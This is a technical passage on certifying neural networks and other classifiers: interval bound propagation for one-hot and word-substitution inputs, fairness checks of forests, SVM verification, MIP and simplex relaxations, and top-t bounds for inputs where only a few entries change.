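Each first-layer neuron computes a linear function of the inputs before its activation, so the one-hot rule gives the range of that function. Applying an increasing activation to both ends gives the range of the neuron's output. If the groups and the numerical inputs vary freely, this range is exact, and one pass over the weights computes it for every first-layer neuron. From the second layer on, the bounds can be loose again, because two neurons may need different categories to reach their extremes and so cannot reach them together.

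### Two neurons and three categories

Suppose a network receives only the weather, coded as dry, rain or snow, and outputs $h_1+h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two ReLU neurons. The first neuron has weights −1, 3 and 1 for the three categories, and the second has weights 2, −2 and 1.

| | Dry | Rain | Snow | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 3 | 1 | $[0,3]$ |
| $h_2$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | $[0,2]$ |
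| $h_1+h_2$ | 2 | 3 | 2 | $[2,3]$ |

The one-hot rule finds the ranges of $h_1$ and $h_2$ exactly, and IBP then adds them to get $[0,5]$. Neither endpoint can be reached, because an output of 5 would need rain for the first neuron and dry weather for the second, and an output of 0 would need the reverse. Using the sign rule on the cube $[0,1]^3$ instead of the one-hot rule gives $[0,4]$ and $[0,3]$ for the two neurons and a looser bound of $[0,7]$ for the output.

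The network can produce only three pairs $(h_1,h_2)$, which are the corners of a triangle with area ½. The box that IBP passes to the next layer has area 6.

If only one group is unknown, the simple remedy is to run the network once per category, which here takes three runs and gives $[2,3]$. With several unknown groups, the number of runs is the product of the group sizes. A compromise is to fix one group at each of its categories in turn, use the one-hot rule and IBP for the others, and keep the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. This multiplies the computation by the number of categories in the fixed group. In each run, the bounds for all neurons then assume the same category for that group, though they may still assume different categories for the others.

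### Word substitution

Text is the largest application of one-hot inputs. Each word is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and a network usually starts by looking up the word's vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. The lookup is a linear layer, because multiplying a table of word vectors by a word's one-hot code picks out that word's column.

In a word-substitution attack, an attacker replaces words with similar ones until a classifier's output changes. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let every word in a text change at once, each to any word on its own list. The film reviews in their test data have a median of $10^{31}$ variants and up to $10^{271}$, too many to check individually.

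They put a box around the vectors of the permitted words at each position and pass these boxes through the rest of the network with IBP. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest to the largest value among these vectors, which is the one-hot rule applied to the lookup layer. The box also contains vectors that don't correspond to any word.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, put the first boxes around the outputs of the first layer after the lookup, instead of around the word vectors. They pass each sentence with one permitted substitution through that layer and record the smallest and largest output of every neuron. Suppose two interchangeable words have vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a neuron adds the coordinates. The neuron outputs 1 for both words, so this method gives $[1,1]$, while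 a box around the vectors gives $[0,2]$.

Huang and colleagues compute first-layer ranges that are exact for one substitution. If the attacker may make several substitutions, they multiply each single change by the number allowed, which keeps the bounds sound but makes them looser.

Jia and colleagues also found that drawing the box later in the network gave higher certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the bounds prove safe from every permitted change. Their models apply a trained linear layer and a ReLU to each word vector separately, and they draw the box around the results. When they drew it before this layer, or left the layer out, no convolutional network they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set. When they drew it after the layer, the same kind of network reached 74.2% on test reviews.

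### Certified accuracies in 2019

Jia and colleagues chose up to eight substitutes for each word from its nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. They used a language model to remove substitutes that made the test sentence implausible. The two tasks were classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). In SNLI, the attacker could change only the second sentence.

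| Task and model | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | with random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | with IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | with random substitutions | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | with IBP | 75.0% | 72.7% |

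The attack is a search that may miss the worst variant, so the true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. The gap is under one point for the IBP-trained review classifier. For the other two review classifiers, IBP proves almost nothing, and the table does not show how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from weaknesses that the attack missed. IBP training also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

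Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, and attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

A simpler defence would be to give all interchangeable words the same vector, which makes substitution harmless. Jia and colleagues found that this makes the classes of words too broad. Grouping words with their neighbours, and with the neighbours of those neighbours, puts 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one class, which includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

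Huang and colleagues used shorter texts and smaller substitution sets. They took synonyms from a paraphrase database, and for typos they allowed each character one replacement from an adjacent key. A film-review sentence with three typos, the largest case, had at most 1,436,026 variants, so they could test every one and measure the true robust accuracy.

Adversarial training trains a network on the worst variants that an attack finds. Against three typos, a network trained this way kept 74.9% accuracy under attack, but the exhaustive test showed that it classified only 25.8% of sentences correctly in all their variants. The IBP-trained network scored 73.1% on both measures. On synonyms the difference was small, 74.6% against 76.5%, probably because there were far fewer variants for the attack to miss. In one case that the attack missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million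 times" switched the prediction from negative to positive.

The certified figures in the two papers cannot be used to compare the two ways of drawing the first box, because the texts, the substitution sets and the number of permitted changes all differ. Jia and colleagues' test of the delayed box is better evidence, because it changed only the treatment of the word vectors. A similar effect came from changing the vectors themselves. Huang and colleagues found that vectors that place synonyms close together let IBP verify up to 33.2% more examples, even in an ordinarily trained network. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected IBP bounds to loosen with depth.

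### After interval bounds on text

Later researchers mostly changed the method. *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Xu and co-authors (2020) certified up to six synonym substitutions with linear relaxations, and that Bonaert and co-authors (2021) certified transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote, so it does not need to pass bounds through the network. An attacker who swaps a few words can change the distribution of these copies only by a limited amount, so they cannot overturn a large enough majority. The method needs only the model's outputs, and Ye and colleagues applied it to BERT, a transformer far larger than the networks of 2019. They report that it clearly beat earlier certified methods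 on film and product reviews. Its guarantee covers the vote, however, while an interval bound covers a single run of the original network. *Text-CRS* (2023) proposes a more general certification framework for attacks on text.

### Decision trees and forests

If each question in a decision tree compares one input with a threshold, the earlier recursion finds the exact range of the tree's outputs on a box. With one-hot inputs, this range can be too wide because the box also contains invalid codes, and the recursion includes leaves that only those codes can reach.

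Ranzato and colleagues verify whether a forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting, treats similar people alike. Their program collects the conditions on the path to each leaf and checks whether any input in the set satisfies them all. For a numerical input, it compares intervals. For a one-hot group, the added constraints allow only valid codes, so the program must find a single category that meets every condition on the group.

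They illustrate the problem with two trees, one testing the indicator for "white" and the other the indicator for "black". The trees disagree on the invalid code $(0,0)$. But this is not an example of a false alarm, because the forest gives white and black people different labels and so is unfair with or without the constraints.

Adding a third tree fixes the example. The first tree votes to approve a loan if the indicator for "white" is 1, the second if the indicator for "black" is 1, and the third always. White and black applicants each get two votes, so the forest approves both. On $(0,0)$ only the third tree votes to approve, so the forest refuses. A check on the box would therefore report that colour can change the decision, and the one-hot constraints remove this false alarm.

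A single tree grown from data in the usual way does not have this problem if every category is permitted, because each leaf holds at least one training example, which has a valid code. In a forest, the conditions come from several trees at once, and there may be no training example that satisfies them all. A single tree can also have the problem if the categories are restricted. For example, if the weather can only be rain or snow, the box still contains the all-zero code, which follows the path for "neither rain nor snow" to a leaf for dry days.

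Ranzato and colleagues measured fairness on five standard data sets. In one of their tests, two people count as similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender in the income data or race in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The table gives the share of test cases for which the program proved that changing the attribute never changes the decision:

| Data set | Random forest | Fairness-trained tree |
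|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 91.71% | 100% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 48.01% | 100% |
| Crime | 86.22% | 100% |
| Credit (German) | 91.50% | 100% |
| Health | 7.84% | 99.99% |

The fairness-trained trees come from a genetic algorithm that ranks candidate trees by accuracy and verified fairness. The fairness-trained trees were on average 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the forests.

Ranzato and colleagues give no figures for the same checks without the one-hot constraints, so the number of false alarms the constraints avoided is unknown. For the trees it may have been close to zero. The trees' scores for small changes in numerical inputs were practically the same whether or not the sensitive attribute could change too, as one would expect if the final trees hardly ever test that attribute. The credit tree can easily be fair because it distinguishes so little. It has only two leaves,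 and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) is 52.5%, where a constant answer would get 50%. The constraints probably mattered more for the forests, which are much larger and combine many trees.

### Kernel classifiers

A support vector machine classifies an input by comparing it with certain training examples, called support vectors. A kernel function measures each similarity, and the sign of a weighted sum of the similarities, minus a constant, decides the class. With a linear kernel the score is an ordinary linear model, so the one-hot rule makes it exact. A common nonlinear choice is the radial kernel,

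$$k(x,z)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-z\rVert^2},$$

which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between $x$ and $z$ grows.

Two one-hot codes have a squared distance of 0 if they are the same and 2 if they differ. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the similarity is therefore 1 or about 0.37. Suppose the support vectors are a dry day and a rainy day, each with weight 1. The sum of similarities is 1.37 for a dry or rainy day and 0.74 for a snowy day, so the exact range is $[0.74,1.37]$.

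Bounding each similarity separately over the three codes gives $[0.37,1]$ for each and $[0.74,2]$ for their sum. The sum could reach 2 only on a day that was both dry and rainy. Each support vector acts like a hidden neuron, and the bound is loose for the same reason as in the two-neuron network. Using a box around the codes loosens the lower end too, because the box contains $(0,1,1)$, whose squared distance from a dry day is 3. The bound on the sum then becomes $[0.45,2]$.

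*Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines* (Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, 2024) extends a verifier that computes with zonotopes. The verifier represents every quantity as a constant, plus a multiple of one symbol per input, plus a term that collects the errors from all nonlinear operations. Each symbol can lie anywhere in $[-1,1]$. This representation keeps track of linear dependence, so $x-x$ is exactly 0.

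Zonotopes cannot exactly describe a one-hot group with three categories, because the three codes span a triangle, which lacks the symmetry about a centre that every zonotope has. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separate representation for one-hot groups and combine it with both intervals and zonotopes. They report that this made the analysis more accurate and kept it efficient.

The error term can outweigh the benefit of tracking dependence. In one of Pal and colleagues' toy examples, with two inputs in $[-1,1]$ and the kernel $(x\cdot z+1)^2$, the squares cancel and the score is $z_1-2z_2$, with the exact range $[-3,3]$. The verifier's result has the right coefficients, 1 and −2, but its error term of radius 1 widens the range to $[-4,4]$. Plain interval arithmetic on the kernel formula gives $[-3.75,3.75]$, which is slightly tighter. Unlike interval arithmetic, the zonotope also provides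 the two coefficients, and Pal and colleagues use their absolute values to rank the inputs by importance.

The share of test cases that the verifier proves fair is a lower bound on the true share of fair cases. When a proof fails, a search looks for two similar people whom the classifier treats differently. If it finds such a pair, the case is definitely unfair, so 1 minus the share of these cases is an upper bound.

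### One neuron in a mixed-integer program

An exact verifier can avoid the looseness of IBP bounds by optimizing over the category and the on/off state of each neuron together. As in Sherlock, each ReLU neuron has a 0/1 variable $z$ that records whether it is on. The solver first lets each $z$ take any value from 0 to 1, which relaxes the problem to a linear program. If the network cannot produce the relaxed optimum, the solver splits the problem into the cases $z=0$ and $z=1$ for one neuron and continues in each. A tighter relaxation needs fewer splits.

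A formulation is ideal if $z$ is a whole number at every corner of the relaxed region. A linear program with a bounded region always has an optimum at a corner, so the relaxed optimum of an ideal formulation is also the true optimum, and the solver needs no splits.

The usual formulation is not ideal. For the neuron $h_1$ above, whose linear part $a$ lies in $[-1,3]$, it requires the output $y$ to satisfy

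$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge a,\qquad y\le a+(1-z),\qquad y\le 3z.$$

In snow, $a$ is 1 and the neuron outputs 1. But with $z=\tfrac12$ the relaxed constraints allow an output of 1.5.

Anderson and colleagues derive an ideal formulation for a ReLU neuron fed by one-hot groups. For a single group, sort the weights so that $w_1\le\dots\le w_p$, and let $b$ be the neuron's constant. The two lower limits stay, and there is one upper limit for each category $J$:

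$$y\ \le\ w_J z+\sum_{j>J}(w_j-w_J)\,x_j+bz.$$

For $h_1$, the order is dry, snow, rain, and the three upper limits are

$$y\le -z+2x_{\text{snow}}+4x_{\text{rain}},\qquad y\le z+2x_{\text{rain}},\qquad y\le 3z.$$

In snow, the second limit is $y\le z$, and $z$ is at most 1. Since $y$ must also be at least 1, the only solution is $y=1$ with $z=1$, as it should be.

With several groups, there is one upper limit for every way of choosing one category from each group, and Anderson and colleagues prove that none of these limits is redundant. Five groups of ten categories need 100,000 limits. A solver can start with a few instead of listing them all, solve the linear program, and add the limit that the solution violates most. Finding that limit takes time proportional to the number of indicators.

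### From one neuron to a network

The exactness does not carry over to a network. If a network subtracts one copy of $h_1$ from another, its true output is always 0. But the relaxation lets the input be a mixture of categories, such as 0.75 dry and 0.25 rain. For this mixture, $a$ is 0 and each copy should output 0, but the three upper limits allow any output from 0 to 0.75 when $z=\tfrac14$. The solver can set one copy to 0.75 and the other to 0, so the relaxed maximum of the difference is 0.75. Each copy's region has only whole-number corners, but combining the two regions creates new corners with fractional values.

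This gap disappears once the solver has fixed the category, because the limits then leave each first-layer neuron only one possible output. The same does not apply to neurons in later layers, because their inputs are not one-hot. Relaxing all the neurons of a layer together would be tighter, but still not exact for every deep ReLU network.

Anderson and colleagues proved their one-hot result but tested only the version for boxes, on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The tighter limits cut the average solving time from 1,233 to 174 seconds, with a time cap of 30 minutes per problem. Other verifiers use linear constraints to shrink the search itself. For example, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses them to remove parts of the domains that a verifier has to examine.

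### Carrying a simplex through the layers

Singh and colleagues drop the variable $z$ and get a much shorter description. For a ReLU neuron whose input is a single one-hot group or a vector of probabilities, the tightest convex limits are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)\ \le\ y\ \le\ \sum_i x_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i+b).$$

The upper limit is the average of the neuron's outputs for the separate categories, weighted by the probabilities. It is sound because ReLU is convex, so its output for a mixture never exceeds the mixture of its outputs. At each valid code the two limits agree. One upper limit is enough for any number of categories, while the corresponding description for a box needs exponentially many. (Singh and colleagues let the probabilities sum to less than 1, which adds a term for the all-zero input.)

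For the two-neuron network, this gives $h_1\le 3x_{\text{rain}}+x_{\text{snow}}$ and $h_2\le 2x_{\text{dry}}+x_{\text{snow}}$. Adding them gives

$$h_1+h_2\ \le\ 2x_{\text{dry}}+3x_{\text{rain}}+2x_{\text{snow}}\ \le\ 3,$$

which is the exact upper end, where IBP had 5. The lower end comes out as 1, better than the 0 from IBP but below the true 2. The network does output 1 if the input is 0.6 dry and 0.4 rain, so $[1,3]$ is the exact range over the simplex. A linear model has the same range on the simplex as on the one-hot codes, but a network can have a wider one. If the input is a forecast, $[1,3]$ is the right answer. If it is a known but unspecified category, the bound is still loose.

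Singh and colleagues also carry a simplex from layer to layer in place of a box. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, and their sum is a convex function of the layer's input, so the sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the simplex. Evaluating the layer at every corner gives this maximum. Dividing the outputs by the maximum puts them in a new simplex, and multiplying the next layer's weights by it compensates for the division. In the example, the sums at the three codes are 2, 3 and 2, so the next layer's bounds can use $h_1+h_2\le3$, whereas the box allows the sum to reach 5.

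The verifier, Simplex Verify, combines the new upper limit with an older one that uses only each neuron's interval, and works backwards from the output to the input. The first test used images whose pixels could change by at most a fixed total. A change of variables turns the set of such images into a simplex. On handwritten digits, Simplex Verify verified 44.6% of test images, while the same solver without the new limit verified 31.0%. Both took about 0.04 seconds per image. An off-the-shelf solver that found the best bound for the same relaxation took 72 seconds to reach 45.2%.

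The second test comes closer to one-hot inputs. A classifier named the dish in a photograph with the help of a recipe, and the attacker could replace the recipe with any text from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The network used only the average of the word vectors, so its text input was the proportion of each word. A long enough text can come arbitrarily close to any point in the simplex. The network with the highest verified accuracy classified 86.3% of the test cases correctly with the original recipes. Singh and colleagues verified 42.2% of the cases against every possible text, up from 17.9% without the new limit.

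A network trained on the photographs alone was right 87.8% of the time, and no change to the recipe text can affect it. The network with the verified guarantee was slightly less accurate. Another network, which made real use of the recipes, reached 92.3% accuracy but fell to 19.2% under attack, and Simplex Verify could certify only 1.3% of its answers.

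## Inputs of which only a few can change

Sometimes a few entries of a recorded input may be wrong, but nobody knows which ones. A customer may have mistyped one field of a form, or an attacker may have changed five pixels of an image. Let $\bar x$ be the recorded input, with $k$ entries, and let $[a_i,b_i]$ be an interval around each entry $\bar x_i$. The permitted set consists of every $x$ in the box formed by these intervals that differs from $\bar x$ in at most $t$ entries. It is usually called an $\ell_0$-ball, because the "$\ell_0$ norm" of a change is the number of entries it alters.

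The smallest box around this set is the whole box, because any entry may be the one that changes, so each can reach both ends of its interval. If pixels can take any value from black to white, the box contains every possible image. For a classifier of handwritten digits, that includes clear pictures of all ten digits, so any useful classifier changes its answer somewhere in the box. Even an exact method applied to the box would therefore fail to prove that the answer stays the same.

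Trying each choice of pixels separately takes too long. An image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so there are about $2.4\times10^{12}$ ways to choose five of them (Deng, He and colleagues, *FocusBranch*, 2026).

### The top-t rule

For a linear function there is an exact rule that needs no such search. Write the function as its value at the recorded input plus the effect of the changes:

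$$f(x)=f(\bar x)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x_i-\bar x_i).$$

The most that entry $i$ can add is

$$d_i^+=\max\big(\theta_i(a_i-\bar x_i),\ \theta_i(b_i-\bar x_i)\big),$$

which is never negative. The sign rule adds up all $k$ of these amounts. Here at most $t$ terms of the sum differ from zero, so together they add at most the $t$ largest amounts. Moving exactly those $t$ entries to their better endpoints attains this total, so the bound is exact. For the minimum, subtract the $t$ largest possible decreases.

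Suppose the courier firm has recorded a distance of 2.5 kilometres and three free couriers, for which its model predicts 17.5 minutes. The true distance is between 2 and 3 kilometres, and the true number of couriers is between 1 and 4. Correcting the distance can raise or lower the prediction by up to 2 minutes, and correcting the number of couriers can raise it by up to 3 or lower it by up to 1.5. If at most one entry is wrong, the prediction for the true inputs lies in $[15.5,20.5]$. The box allows both entries to be wrong, which gives the earlier range of $[14,22.5]$.

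A colour pixel has three numbers, which an attacker can change together. For such pixels, the rule adds up the largest amounts for the three numbers in each pixel, then picks the $t$ pixels with the largest totals. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as with the sign rule.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, call this the top-$t$ rule and credit earlier forms of it to two papers from 2020. One of these, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues), adds the $t$ largest absolute weights of each first-layer neuron to the neuron's value. This is sound for pixels between 0 and 1, but it assumes every pixel can move by a full unit in either direction. A black pixel can only become brighter, so it cannot raise the neuron's value if its weight is negative. The amounts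 $d_i^+$ take this into account.

### A worked example

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the rule with a network of three inputs. The recorded input is $(-0.3,\,0,\,0.65)$, each entry may lie anywhere in $[-1,1]$, and at most two may change. The network computes

$$n_1=2y_1-3y_2+7y_3,\qquad n_2=-4y_1+2y_2+3y_3,$$

and outputs $8+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2)$. The task is to prove that the output is never negative.

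At the recorded input, $n_1$ is 3.95. The three entries can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Subtracting all three amounts, as for a box, gives $-12$. Subtracting only the two largest gives $-10.6$. A third method subtracts the largest amount twice, which gives $-19.15$. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen obtain these intervals:

| | Box (sum of all) | Top-$t$ (sum of the two largest) | Twice the largest |
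|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | $[-12,\,12]$ | $[-10.6,\,9.55]$ | $[-19.15,\,9.95]$ |
| $n_2$ | $[-9,\,9]$ | $[-7,\,7.95]$ | $[-7.25,\,8.75]$ |
| Output | $[-1,\,32]$ | $[0.05,\,31.15]$ | $[-0.75,\,34.60]$ |

Only the top-$t$ rule proves the property. Its lower bound of 0.05 is also exact, because the network outputs 0.05 at $(-1,\,1,\,0.65)$, where $n_1$ is negative and $n_2$ is 7.95.

The property is false on the box, so a tighter method would not have helped there. At $(-1,\,1,\,\tfrac57)$, which changes all three entries, $n_1$ is 0 and $n_2$ is about 8.14, so the output is $-\tfrac17$.

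The upper end, 31.15, is loose. It comes from the linear relaxation that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use after the first layer. Plain IBP, started from the same intervals for $n_1$ and $n_2$, gives $8+2\cdot9.55=27.1$, which the network attains at $(1,\,-1,\,0.65)$. The looseness does not affect the proof, which needs only the lower end.

### The convex hull

The third method in the table comes from a convex set that contains the permitted set. A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, so a verifier that works with linear bounds loses no precision by using the hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out what the hull is.

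They measure each change as a fraction of the room available on that side:

$$\delta_i=\frac{x_i-\bar x_i}{b_i-\bar x_i}\ \text{ if } x_i>\bar x_i,\qquad \delta_i=\frac{\bar x_i-x_i}{\bar x_i-a_i}\ \text{ if } x_i<\bar x_i,$$

and $\delta_i=0$ if the entry has not changed. On $[-1,1]$, lowering an entry from 0.7 to 0.3 uses $0.4/1.7$, or about 0.24, of the room below it. Their theorem is that the convex hull consists of exactly those points of the box for which $\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k\le t$.

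For one direction, every permitted input satisfies the inequality, since at most $t$ of its fractions are above zero and none exceeds 1. The box and the set defined by the inequality are both convex, so their intersection contains the hull.

For the other direction, it is enough to look at the corners of the intersection, because a closed and bounded convex set is the hull of its corners. Suppose that some $\delta_i$ at a point in the intersection lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the fractions sum to less than $t$, entry $i$ can move slightly both ways without leaving the set, so the point is in the middle of a segment and is not a corner. If they sum to exactly $t$, which is a whole number, a second fraction must also lie strictly between 0 and 1. Either of the two can then increase slightly while the other decreases by the same amount, so again the point is not a corner. At a corner, every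 fraction is therefore 0 or 1 and at most $t$ of them are 1, so the corner is a permitted input.

Without the box, the inequality describes a larger shape, the scaled polytope. One entry can then use the whole budget and move $t$ times as far as its interval allows, so the maximum of a linear function on the polytope is $f(\bar x)$ plus $t$ times the largest $d_i^+$. This bound can be tighter or looser than the box bound. For $n_1$ in the example, the polytope gives a looser lower bound ($-19.15$ against $-12$) but a tighter upper bound ($9.95$ against $12$).

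### Almost equal volumes, very different bounds

With many inputs, the scaled polytope has almost the same volume as the hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the excess volume shrinks to zero exponentially as the number of inputs grows, while the box becomes far larger than both.

Its bounds are nevertheless much looser. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, so the bound depends on how far the polytope's spikes extend, not on their volume. The region where a given entry overshoots its interval is a thin spike that makes up a share $(1-\tfrac1t)^k$ of the polytope. For 50 inputs and $t=2$, that share is $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$, but the spike's tip is twice as far from $\bar x$ as the end of the interval. If $t=5$ and the five largest amounts are 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the largest increase is 25 over the polytope and 9 over the hull.

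Tests on real networks gave the same result. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen took three MNIST classifiers with one image each, drew 500 random pixel sets of every size up to 200, and let up to six pixels in each set change. The top-$t$ rule never had a lower success rate than the box, and its advantage was greatest for small $t$ or large sets. For $t$ above 4, even the box did better than the scaled polytope.

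### Results on whole images

When any pixel of the image may change, the rule is often too weak by itself. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built it into GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation, and let one pixel change in each of the first 100 test images. An exact verifier supplied the number of images whose classification really was safe:

| Data and network | Safe images | Verified with the top-$t$ rule alone |
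|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), small convolutional | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), medium convolutional | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 61 | 0 |

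The rule is exact for each linear function, so the loss of precision comes from how the verifier handles the ReLUs. As with one-hot groups, the bounds for different neurons may be based on different changes, although only one pixel can change.

Training can make up for some of this. Chiang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on their version of the bound, followed by IBP. With one changed pixel, the bound certified 96.0% of MNIST test images and 40.0% of CIFAR-10 images. With ten, it certified 86.8% and 25.6%. The CIFAR-10 networks were poor classifiers even on unaltered images, and the one trained for a single changed pixel got only 48.4% of them right.

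The rule is more useful inside an exact verifier. CoVerD, an earlier verifier from the same group, chooses sets of pixels so that every combination of $t$ pixels lies in at least one set. For four pixels and $t=2$, the sets $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,2,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$ are enough. CoVerD puts a box around each set, with all other pixels fixed, and splits the set into smaller ones if the proof fails. It may do this a million times for one image. With the top-$t$ rule, the verifier no longer has to allow all pixels in a set to change at once, so it can verify larger sets and needs fewer of them.

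On the hardest benchmarks for eight networks, with ten images each, this made verifying safe images 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Verification became 3.17 times as fast for one of the clothing classifiers on which the rule alone had verified nothing. The comparison leaves out images on which the old version reached the five-hour limit every time. One MNIST network had three such images, and the new version finished each in 72 to 149 minutes.

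The gain was less reliable for images that an attack could change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report results for seven networks, and on four of them the new version ran at 0.85 to 0.97 times the old speed. They add that it was slower only on images that both versions settled within minutes.

Deng and colleagues later refined the rule. Their verifier, FocusBranch, splits the problem into cases such as "at least two of the four changed pixels are in this set". The bound for that case adds the two largest amounts inside the set to the two largest of the rest. This is tighter than the plain rule if the largest amounts lie outside the set. With five changed pixels and half an hour per image, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 instances, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the top-$t$ rule and 100 for CoVerD without it. Some of the improvement comes from computing many bounds in parallel, which CoVerD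 cannot do.

### When a category changes

Changing the category in a one-hot group changes exactly two indicators. The old category's indicator falls from 1 to 0, and the new one's rises from 0 to 1. Because the two changes must go in opposite directions, this is more restricted than the general case of $t=2$.

The top-$t$ rule ignores this if it treats the indicators as separate inputs. The four destinations from before have weights of 3 for a tower block, 2.5 for an office, 1 for a house and −2 for a locker. If the form's entry is "house", the rule with $t=2$ switches on "tower block" and "office" while leaving "house" on. This gives an upper bound of $1+3+2.5=6.5$, the same as the box bound. With $t=1$ the rule gives 4, although no valid code differs from the code for "house" in just one indicator.

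Counting the whole group as one input fixes this. The most the group can add is the largest weight of any reachable category minus the weight of the recorded one, here $3-1=2$. The proof of the top-$t$ rule still works, because it relies only on the terms of the sum being able to change separately. Suppose the form also records the weather as "rain", which has weight 3, and the other weather categories have weights 0 and 10. The two recorded answers contribute $1+3=4$ minutes. A wrong destination can add 2 or subtract 3, and wrong weather can add 7 or subtract 3. The contribution therefore lies in $[1,11]$ if at most one answer is wrong, and in $[-2,13]$ if both may be wrong.

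Word substitution has the same structure, with one group per position in the sentence. If up to $t$ words may change, the exact bound on the increase in a first-layer neuron is the sum of the $t$ largest increases, counting only the largest that a permitted substitute causes at each position. Huang and colleagues considered the convex hull of all the altered sentences infeasible to work with, so they instead multiply each single-word change by $t$, which allows an increase of $t$ times the largest one. If the largest increases at three positions are 4, 1 and 1, and two words may change, their method allows an increase of 8, while the exact maximum is 5.

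## Where treating quantities as independent loosens the bounds

A box records no relation between quantities, so IBP must allow combinations of values that cannot occur. This can loosen the bounds when a formula uses one variable several times, when neurons in the same layer share inputs, and when IBP puts a new box at each layer around a set that lies at an angle to the axes. These sources are related, since writing the whole network as one formula would turn them all into repeated variables. But the looseness from each grows at a different rate and needs a different fix.

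### One variable used several times

*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the dependency problem with two linear expressions, $A=1+x+2y$ and $B=1-x-2y+z$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ lie in $[-1,1]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[-2,4]$ for $A$ and $[-3,5]$ for $B$, so it bounds their sum by $[-5,9]$. Collecting the terms first gives $A+B=2+z$, which lies in $[1,3]$. The interval bound is seven times as wide as the exact range because interval arithmetic lets $x$ and $y$ take different values in $A$ and in $B$.

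For linear formulas, collecting terms removes the problem entirely. It is the same repair as subtracting two class scores before bounding them.

### Neurons that share inputs

The earlier network with inputs $p$ and $q$ in $[0,1]$ computes $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)$ and outputs $h_2-h_1$. Its IBP bound is $[-1,2]$, looser than the exact range $[0,2]$, because IBP treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent even though they share their inputs.

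Without the ReLUs, collecting terms would give $(p+q)-(p-q)=2q$ and the exact range. The ReLUs prevent this because the formula for $h_1$ changes where $p=q$, so there is no single linear expression to simplify. To do better than IBP, a verifier must either approximate the ReLU by something linear or treat the two sides of $p=q$ separately.

### Drawing a new box at every layer

Take the square $[-1,1]^2$ and rotate it by 45 degrees, which is what a linear layer with outputs $(x-y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ does. The result is a diamond with corners at distance $\sqrt2$ along the axes. The smallest box around the diamond has half-width $\sqrt2$ and twice its area. IBP passes this box to the next layer, which rotates the whole box, including the corners that the diamond never reached. Eight such layers turn the square through a full circle and back onto itself, while the box has grown by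 a factor of $\sqrt2$ eight times:

| Rotations | True half-width | IBP half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

This growth, called the wrapping effect, comes from repeating the step. Each step already returns the smallest box that contains the image of the previous box, so no better rule for a single layer would help.

For linear layers with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_k$ and an input box of radius $r$, IBP computes the radius $|W_k|\cdots|W_1|\,r$, while the exact radius is $|W_k\cdots W_1|\,r$. IBP's radius can be larger because IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel. The two radii are equal if all the weights are non-negative. For the eight rotations, the product $W_8\cdots W_1$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every box unchanged.

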